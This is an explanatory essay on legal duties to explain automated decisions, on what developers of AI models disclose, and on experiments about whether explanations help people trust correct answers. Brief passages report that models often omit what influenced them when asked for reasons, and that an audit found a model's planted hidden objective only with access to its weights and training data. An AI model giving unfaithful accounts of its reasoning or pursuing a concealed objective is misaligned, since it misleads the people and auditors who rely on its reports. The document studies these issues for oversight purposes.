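The leading European case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The agency replied that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough. It had said that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

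An Austrian court ruled against the agency in October 2019. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had met its obligations, even though it had supplied nothing more. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

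The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that this right is meant to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, and that they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons.

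The explanation therefore has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. CK could have received the formula on the expert's list and still not known what to dispute. The Court suggested that for a credit profile it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Complex calculations don't excuse a company from giving an explanation.

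According to the Court, the "meaningful information" the agency had to provide still included an explanation of why the score that counted differed from the one CK received. The words "actually applied" thus come close to legally requiring faithfulness, since a clear account of some other calculation would not satisfy them.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The authority or court can therefore check an explanation even if the person who receives it cannot.

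### From a credit profile to a letter

The case was about credit scoring, but the GDPR covers personal data in any form, including a letter about someone's kitchen. The Court's objection to bare formulas applies even more strongly to a language model, whose formula has billions of weights. The insurer also couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody fully understands such models.

The Court's suggestion about different data is harder to apply to a letter than to a credit profile. An engineer can change one entry in a credit profile, such as age or address, and recalculate the score. A letter has no separate entries, so she has to decide what counts as a change.

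Suppose she replaces "five weeks" with "five months" in the sentence about how long the claimant has had her policy. The probability of a flag falls from 0.71 to 0.62, which is still above the threshold. With "two years" it falls to 0.43. The insurer can tell the claimant that it would have paid her without delay if her policy had been two years old. This is true of the model it used, and checking it took only two extra runs.

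An explanation that mentions only the date may still be incomplete. If correcting the spelling also lowers the probability to 0.57, the spelling made a difference too. The judgment does not specify how many changes a company must try, or whether a customer's spelling is among the data the company has to explain. A careful insurer would use input attribution to score every sentence, change the ones with high scores, and also test features that should not matter, such as spelling and surname.

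Models often leave out what influenced them when asked for their reasons. Sending her the model's own explanation would be easier for the insurer, and the explanation would probably be concise and intelligible. But without testing it, the insurer would have no grounds for saying that it gave the principles actually applied.

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how. With text, how the company used it matters more, because "We used your letter" would fully identify the data without telling the person anything useful.

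### Four duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, while Annex I concerns products such as lifts and medical devices. Four of the Act's articles deal with information for different audiences.

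**Article 13** protects deployers by requiring providers of high-risk systems to make the systems' operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and arrangements for human oversight and, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. "Interpret" refers to the output, not to the computation inside the model. For instance, a hospital would learn from the instructions that a score of 0.8 is less reliable for children.

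**Article 50** requires notice that a speaker or some content is artificial, but this notice doesn't help anyone judge whether the content is correct. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), an account by a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system by their first interaction with it, unless this is obvious. The duty covers chatbots and voice assistants but not a human adviser who uses AI suggestions. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no person has reviewed it.

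**Article 53** requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk as defined in the Act.

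**Article 86**, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, is the only one of the four that gives rights to people like CK. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, except one used for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

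Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it covers an applicant whose loan a bank clerk refuses because of a model's score. But the right is limited to systems listed in Annex III, so it may not cover a patient whose doctor relies on diagnostic software, much of which is high-risk only as a medical device under Annex I.

BEUC, a European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86. Its paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already provides a similar right and the article covers only high-risk systems. The point about human involvement seems to me the best reply, but it matters only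 for uses listed as high-risk.

### Removed posts and training data

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends her account, must normally send her a statement of reasons. In it, the service must identify the facts it relied on and the law or contract term it applied, explain how she can appeal, and disclose any use of automated means to find the post or reach the decision.

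Suppose the claimant posts an angry review of her insurer, and a platform's language model classifies it as harassment. The platform must tell her which rule she broke and why it considers the review a breach, but it doesn't have to report which words raised the model's score. If the review broke the rule, the reason is sound however the model reached its classification. If it didn't, she can show that from the rule and the text. She can't challenge an insurance flag this way, because no published rule defines a suspicious letter.

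California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI for the public to post a summary of the datasets used to train it. The summary must list the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and approximate number of data points, and the period of collection. Developers must also state whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether they used synthetic data. Researchers and copyright owners can use the summary to ask better questions, but it can't explain an individual output.

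### What applies now, and who enforces it

In July 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The AI Act dates below follow *Article 113* as amended.

| Duty | Who must inform whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Company behind an automated decision to the person affected | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
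| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers to users and the public | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Model developer to authorities, other companies and the public | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | 2 August 2026, on the wording of the Act |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting service to user | 17 February 2024 |
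| AB 2013 | Developer to the public | 1 January 2026 |

Providers of generative systems already on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. A high-risk system already on the market when its rules take effect doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly.

The wording of the AI Act does not make clear when Article 86 starts to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by another law firm, confirms that the delay for high-risk systems is limited to Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in Chapter III and doesn't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no "high-risk" system and so doesn't have to give explanations under Article 86.

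Enforcement is stronger for the large AI companies than for the businesses that use their models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems built on them by the same company or group, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, lists the Office's new powers, which include demanding information, conducting evaluations and imposing fines. The Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

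National authorities supervise most other deployers, including banks and insurers. The Omnibus cites the late establishment of these authorities and missing technical standards as reasons for the delay. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, but a complaint is of little use in a country whose authority isn't ready.

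Data protection authorities are long established, yet CK waited more than five years between the Austrian court's first ruling and the European court's ruling, and the case then went back to Vienna for a decision. The EU was also negotiating changes to the GDPR when Kowalski wrote in August 2026, so the GDPR right at issue may change.

### The claim letter under these rules

If the insurer and the claimant are both in an EU country, most of the AI Act's duties still don't help her. Annex III covers insurance only where a system assesses risk or sets prices for life and health policies. It also covers credit scoring, except for systems that detect financial fraud. A model that checks household claims for fraud doesn't appear to be on the list, so Articles 13 and 86 would not apply.

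Adding a human reviewer would not change this. Kowalski reports that the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved. A similar model used by the insurer to price health policies would be high-risk even if an employee approved every price.

Article 50 does not require a notice either, because the claimant never interacts with the model that reads her letter. If she complained through a chatbot on the insurer's website, the chatbot would have to identify itself as AI, but it wouldn't have to explain the flag. Article 53 entitles the insurer to information about the underlying model and the public to a summary of its training content. AB 2013 might lead the developer to publish a similar summary, but it would not include the old case files the insurer used to adapt the model for its staff.

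The remaining law is the GDPR, and the right that CK relied on is clearest when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The claimant can argue that the insurer's software withholds payment from everyone who scores above 0.6 before any employee reads the letter, and that she has no usable kitchen in the meantime. The insurer can reply that the flag only starts an investigation and that a person makes the final decision.

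An earlier ruling helps her somewhat. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Her case differs because her insurer produces and uses its own score. But if its investigators almost always keep payment on hold after a flag, then by the same reasoning the model has arguably made the decision.

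If she wins, the insurer could satisfy the Court of Justice by telling her in a short letter that software scored her claim letter at 0.71, that it delays payment for scores above 0.6, and that a two-year-old policy would have lowered her score to 0.43. If spelling had also made the difference, the insurer would have to tell her that too. She could then send proof of her earlier insurance and ask for a person to reconsider the delay.

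If she loses, she can still request her personal data. The Court treated a credit profile that a company generates about a person as data that person may access. The same should hold for a fraud score, although national law can restrict access in some circumstances. She would then learn that her score was 0.71, but not necessarily why.

The insurer might reasonably object that explaining flags would teach fraudsters to wait a few months before they claim. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a similar risk in finance, where a company could write its reports to influence a model that estimates its value. But the insurer can't withhold its criteria just by calling them a trade secret. It has to show them to the authority or a court, which might let the insurer disclose that the policy's age mattered without revealing the exact cut-off.

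### No duty to understand the mechanism

None of these duties requires anyone to understand the computation inside a model. Article 13 requires instructions and known limits, which a provider can establish by testing. Article 50 requires only notices and marks. The documentation under Article 53 includes a model's architecture, size and training process, which developers know even if they can't say what its neurons represent. AB 2013 concerns data, and the Digital Services Act concerns the facts and rules behind a decision.

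Article 86 comes closer, because a model's score may be one of the "main elements" of a decision. Even then, the deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision, which it can do by stating what the model assessed, how much weight the score had and what else the staff considered.

The best argument for a duty to understand the mechanism rests on the words "actually applied" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since a company arguably can't know which principles a language model applied without looking inside it. But the Court rejected a description of every step as too detailed, and suggested that it might be enough to state what would have changed the result. An engineer can find this out by running the model on altered inputs, without access to its weights.

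The law requires what Liao and Vaughan call functional understanding. This suits the claimant, who can contest her one decision once she knows that the age of her policy mattered. It is less adequate for a regulator who wants assurance that the model never uses surnames, because testing the model on altered letters can't provide it.

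## What do developers disclose about their models?

The insurer adapted another company's language model to read its claim letters, so its engineer can't look up which texts the original was trained on or how the developer tested it. European law requires developers to disclose some of this information, but she can get much of it only if the developer chooses to publish it.

### From data statements to system cards

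Researchers began to propose standard formats in 2018. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman suggested that datasets for language processing should come with a data statement, which records why the makers chose the texts, which varieties of a language they contain, and who wrote and labelled them. If the insurer had adapted its model on old letters almost entirely from native speakers, it would have known from a data statement to check the model's flags on letters from non-native speakers.

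In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that dataset creators publish datasheets explaining how they collected the data and what it is suitable for. The idea came from the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and report its error rates separately for different groups of people.

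Developers of the most capable models now publish longer system cards, which describe a model together with its safeguards and focus on its dangers. For example, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra includes results on misbehaviour and monitorability but leaves out the model's architecture.

### How the Transparency Index works

Since 2023, a group of researchers has scored companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many different products. The third edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, and the other 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about problems.

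The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from a program built on Claude 4. Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed in 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then dispute its scores or clarify its disclosures. These responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

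The companies' average transparency score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. This edition was still current when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October 2026.

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall since then probably overstates the decline in disclosure. Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and some of the rest were stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities simply as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The evidence also changed, because 14 companies had reported on themselves in 2024. Mistral was one of them but did not do so in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in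 AI is on the Decline*.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

### What companies disclose least

Wan and colleagues also report the average share of points that companies earned in each area:

| Area | Example of what counts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | Size of the training data and its mix of languages | 15% |
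| Usage data | What people use the model for | 25% |
| Compute | Computing power and energy used in training | 26% |
| Impact | Which products and customers use the model | 29% |
| Data acquisition | Main sources of licensed, crawled and synthetic data | 31% |
| Risks | Tests for dangerous behaviour, with results | 32% |
| Acceptable use policy | Which uses the company forbids | 69% |
| Downstream mitigations | Safeguards for companies that build on the model | 75% |

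Companies disclose their rules for customers much more readily than what they put into a model. OpenAI earned 80 per cent of the points for disclosing the safety measures built into its model o3, but none for disclosing data properties, compute or basic facts about the model, such as its size. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

Published test results are less informative than they look because developers leave out details needed to check and interpret them. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how many of the test questions were also in the training data, and this overlap can make a model's score misleadingly high. For example, a model that answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly scores 80 per cent. If 300 of the questions were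 in its training data and it got all of those right, it answered only 500 of the other 700 correctly, or 71 per cent. A customer with new questions should expect a score closer to 71 per cent than to 80.

### What the score leaves out

Exame points out that the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. The claimant with the flooded kitchen could get a worse decision from a well-documented model than from one whose developer discloses little.

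A company can also earn a point without telling the public the fact in question, either by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it, or by stating that a contract forbids disclosure. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing a chart of the company's teams earns as much as disclosing the languages in the training data. The scorers work from reports and public documents, not from the company's own files, so a point shows that a company made a specific statement but not that the statement is true.

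The index also leaves out universities and non-profit organisations, although some of the most open models come from them.

### Access, weights or everything

A developer can release a model, in whole or in part, instead of describing it. How much it releases determines which properties outsiders can check for themselves.

| Release | Example | What outsiders can do | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
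| Access through an interface | Claude 4 | Alter the input and compare outputs | Weights, training data and control over changes |
| Open weights | DeepSeek-R1 | Also read activations and keep a fixed copy | Training data, and usually the training code |
| Full openness | OLMo | Also search the training data and repeat the training | The computing power to repeat it, in most cases |

Access through an interface was the most common form of release among the notable models of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises a Stanford report. Few developers shared their training code. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* gives a lower score to interfaces that limit which tokens a customer can see. It scores access to the training data separately from access to the weights.

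Marketing often hides these differences. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) examined more than 45 generative systems on 14 dimensions, including training data, documentation and licences, and found that many models advertised as open source are open-weight at best. The European Open Source AI Index is now based on their framework. In August 2026 it listed about 120 model families, apparently from most to least open. YuLan, Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo are first. Meta calls Llama 3.1 open source, the same label that the makers of BLOOMZ use (Dingemanse, 2024), but Llama 3.1 is in the bottom third. Lumo is last. It is an assistant from the company Proton, which the index's news page accuses of "open-washing".

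IBM's Granite is in the lower half of the list, despite IBM's record score for transparency. The comparison is rough because the two indexes covered different versions of Granite. But they also measure different things, since a company can describe its training data in detail without sharing it.

Apertus is a fully open model from two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to DataEthics.eu, its developers have released the training code, the scripts that prepared the data, the evaluation tools, full documentation and intermediate versions of the model. Intermediate versions let researchers see when in training a model developed a behaviour. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five of the training data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. The summary for Apertus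 got top marks, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. In March 2026 they could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

### Tracing an answer through 4.6 trillion tokens

OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in the United States. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry for the version released in December 2025 lists public training data for every stage, weights, documented training code, datasheets, a model card and a detailed technical paper, all under a licence that permits commercial use.

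Public data makes it possible to search for where an answer might have come from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an answer from an earlier OLMo model with all of that model's training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
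2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten passages that contain each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the answer, using a standard search-engine formula, and colours them by relevance.

The tool measures how distinctive a stretch of text is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, with a lower product meaning a more distinctive stretch. If "of", "the" and "house" have frequencies of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.0004, the product for "of the house" is 6 × 10⁻⁷. If "burst" has a frequency of 0.00001 and "stopcock" one of 0.000001, the product for "burst stopcock" is 10⁻¹¹, so the tool ranks it higher even though it is shorter. Ranking by length alone retrieved less relevant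 documents.

For the first step, Ai2 prepares a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow it, like the entries in a dictionary, because reading through all the data for each answer would take far too long. Each comparison in a lookup halves the remaining list, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. The longest match for text starting at any point in the answer is always next to where that text would fit in the list, so the program needs only one lookup per starting point. On 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer.

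In one example, OLMo wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in its training data. The user could open the document, find the address of the original web page and decide whether to believe it. In another, OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the training data. But when Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the results, it judged only 63 per cent of the highest-ranked documents relevant.

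### Why a match doesn't show a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. Suppose the insurer's chatbot writes "gradual seepage is not covered", and a search finds the phrase in ten training documents. The model might have written the same words without those ten, because its training data also included thousands of policies that make the point in other words.

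A document can also influence an answer without sharing a long phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on passages of more than 15. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

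Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to this problem in 2017, are aimed at the cause. They estimate how an output would have changed if the developer had left a document *z* out of the training data:

Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the output, such as the score for "yes", *n* is the number of training documents, and *L*(*z*) is the model's prediction error on *z*. The symbol ∇ stands for the sensitivity of a quantity to each of the model's weights. The table *H* describes how steeply the average error rises when the weights move away from their trained values.

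For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is the amount it predicts for every claim, and it learned from four claims of £2,000, £4,000, £6,000 and £8,000. If the error is half the squared difference, training sets the weight to the average, £5,000. Both ∇*f* and *H* are then 1, and the sensitivity of the error on the largest claim is 5,000 − 8,000 = −3,000. The formula predicts that removing this claim would change the output by −3,000/4, or −£750, to £4,250. Retraining on the other three claims gives £4,000, so the estimated change has the right direction and roughly the right size, and calculating it requires no retraining.

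For a model with 32 billion weights, *H* would have about 10²¹ entries. Researchers can approximate it, but Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for training data of trillions of tokens. The formula also assumes that training has found the weights with the lowest error and that one document changes them only slightly, and the first assumption is doubtful for large networks. For now, a user can search all the training text quickly without establishing what caused an answer, or estimate the causes from only part of the text. Anyone with a fully open model could settle the question by training it again without the suspect documents, but few people could afford to do that for a single answer.

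### Reasons for secrecy

Competition is the most obvious reason to withhold information. A rival that knew a developer's data mix and how it used computing power could copy what worked. IBM discloses such things and has stayed in business, and it uses its openness as a selling point with business customers. But IBM puts the total cost of one of its Granite models at only $10 million, so its example proves little about companies that spend far more and may have more worth copying.

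Copyright gives developers another reason to keep their data sources secret, since a list of sources can help the people who sue them. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. This risk explains the secrecy but is a weaker justification for it because, as Blankvoort and colleagues argue, copyright holders can't check whether a company respects their wishes unless they know what it used. Blankvoort and colleagues also think that if small teams can publish a proper summary of their data, rich companies can too. Rich companies can surely do the work, but a team that trained on public data it had already released has less to fear from publishing one.

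Privacy is a reason both for and against disclosing training data. Training text contains personal information, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could make it easier to find. But data protection authorities need to know whether a model learned from sensitive data, and they can learn a good deal from a description of the sources, even if the text isn't published. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Amazon, Google, Meta and others don't state whether users who ask for their data to be deleted can also have it removed from the training data.

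The danger of misuse is a strong argument against releasing the weights of the most capable models. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the safeguards away, and the developer can't recall the copies. But this danger doesn't justify hiding which languages are in the training data or how much energy training used. Disclosure can even reduce misuse. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) discusses Anthropic's reports on how people have abused its models, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic publishes these reports partly so that governments and other developers can recognise similar threats.

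Some companies, including Anthropic and Google, have also cited security as a reason for withholding some information. Yet both are among the eight of 13 companies in the Transparency Index that describe how they protect their models' weights from theft.

Much of this conflict disappears if the developer discloses confidential information to an auditor instead of the public. An auditor could compare the test questions with the training data and publish only the corrected result, such as the 71 per cent in the earlier example. In Anthropic's test with a planted objective, only the teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. This is good evidence that private access can reveal things that are impossible to find with public access alone.

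The insurer then has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for payment, tools or permission. The UK's AI Security Institute was in this position when OpenAI restricted how it could process chains of thought. Outsiders often can't tell who has had access. Only five of the 13 companies name the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks, and only Amazon and IBM disclose whether they give outsiders special access and to how many.

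### Same name, different model

All of these disclosures describe a model at one point in time. A developer that offers its model through an interface can retrain it, change its standing instructions or store its weights with fewer digits to save money, while customers still see the same product name. If the insurer's handler had followed the flags for two years and the developer had replaced the model in month 20, most of her record would be about a model the insurer no longer uses.

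All 13 companies in the Transparency Index publish a log of changes. But Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI don't disclose how they number and retire versions, so a customer may not be able to tell which version a given test result belongs to. When a developer updates a model, Artificial Analysis counts only disclosures about the new release, unless the developer states which parts have stayed the same.

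With open weights, the insurer can keep its own copy and calculate a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single weight. If it can only use the model through an interface, it has to watch the model's behaviour instead. It could run the same 500 old letters through the model every Monday and compare the scores. If the number of flags rises from 34 to 61 with no change in its own software, the insurer has good reason to think the developer changed something, and should repeat its earlier tests before relying on them again.

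## Do explanations help people trust the right answers?

Few people who use a language model search its training data or find out which version they have. They read an answer, often with an explanation, and decide whether to act on it. The explanation helps only if it makes them more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. In many experiments, explanations have instead made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

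### What the experiments measure

Researchers studying trust in AI measure several different things. Stated trust is the rating people give when asked how much they trust a system. Acceptance is the share of its answers they adopt. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer. Human-AI accuracy is how often people make the right final decision after considering the system's answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as end users' willingness to adopt an AI system and believe its conclusions, a definition someone could meet while accepting every wrong answer.

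Suppose the insurer's staff ask a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions about customers' policies, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. They try it first without explanations and then with one for every answer:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All answers accepted | 74 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Right answers accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
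| Gap between the two rates | 30 points | 10 points |
| Final decisions that are right | 74 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

With explanations, the gap between the staff's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10. Their acceptance now depends less on whether an answer is right, so their trust is less warranted than before. If the insurer looked only at how often staff accept answers, it would miss this and conclude that explanations had gained their trust.

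The staff are still more accurate with explanations. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so it counts as a correct decision. Without explanations, the staff accept 64 right answers and reject 10 wrong ones, which makes 74 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 76 right answers and reject 3 wrong ones, which makes 79. The total rises because they had been rejecting too many right answers and now reject far fewer. They would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer without reading it.

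With the explanations, staff reject 12 fewer right answers but accept 7 more wrong ones. They are better off without the explanations if accepting a wrong answer does more than 12/7 (about 1.7) times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Telling a customer that her policy covers burst pipes when it doesn't could easily be that much worse than making her wait while someone looks it up.

### Experiments before chatbots

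Early studies of explainable AI often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. The explanations may only have led people to defer to the AI.

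Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions.

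On all three tasks, people helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study with 50 people per condition, that drop in accuracy was smaller when the highlights showed evidence for both verdicts. The researchers then tried explaining the alternative answer only when the AI's confidence was low, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

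### Explanations and sources in a chatbot's answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers, whether or not anyone asks them to. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect people's judgement. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered four of the eight correctly. Its answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

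| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 51.5% |

The first gap is negative because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers looked more believable than its right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by less than 5, so the gap did not fall, unlike in the insurer's office. However, Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Their experiment is good evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept an answer, but not that explanations make people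 worse at telling right from wrong.

Participants could hardly tell a good explanation from a bad one, though. When asked on a seven-point scale whether Theta's response justified its answer, they rated explanations of right answers 5.52 on average and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. The researchers generated both by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65.3 per cent to 27.6 per cent.

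For three of the 12 questions, the explanation of the wrong answer contradicted itself, refuting the answer. One of Theta's explanations, for instance, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and in so few questions that the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

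Sources without an explanation were the most useful addition. They raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When people did click, they took about twice as long and were right more often. Among those shown a wrong answer, 37.0 per cent of people who opened a source ended up with the right answer, compared with 24.2 per cent of those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Kim and colleagues had also checked that the links were real and relevant, which a chatbot's links sometimes aren't.

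Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers back up from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent. But participants also rated answers with both as better justified than answers with sources alone, and chatbot designers have to weigh these two findings against each other.

### Longer answers and admitted doubt

If people find an answer more persuasive just because it comes with an explanation, a longer explanation might persuade them more. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this by asking 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, but did not show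 this to participants.

Steyvers and colleagues measured two kinds of error in people's estimates. Calibration error shows how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and take

Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

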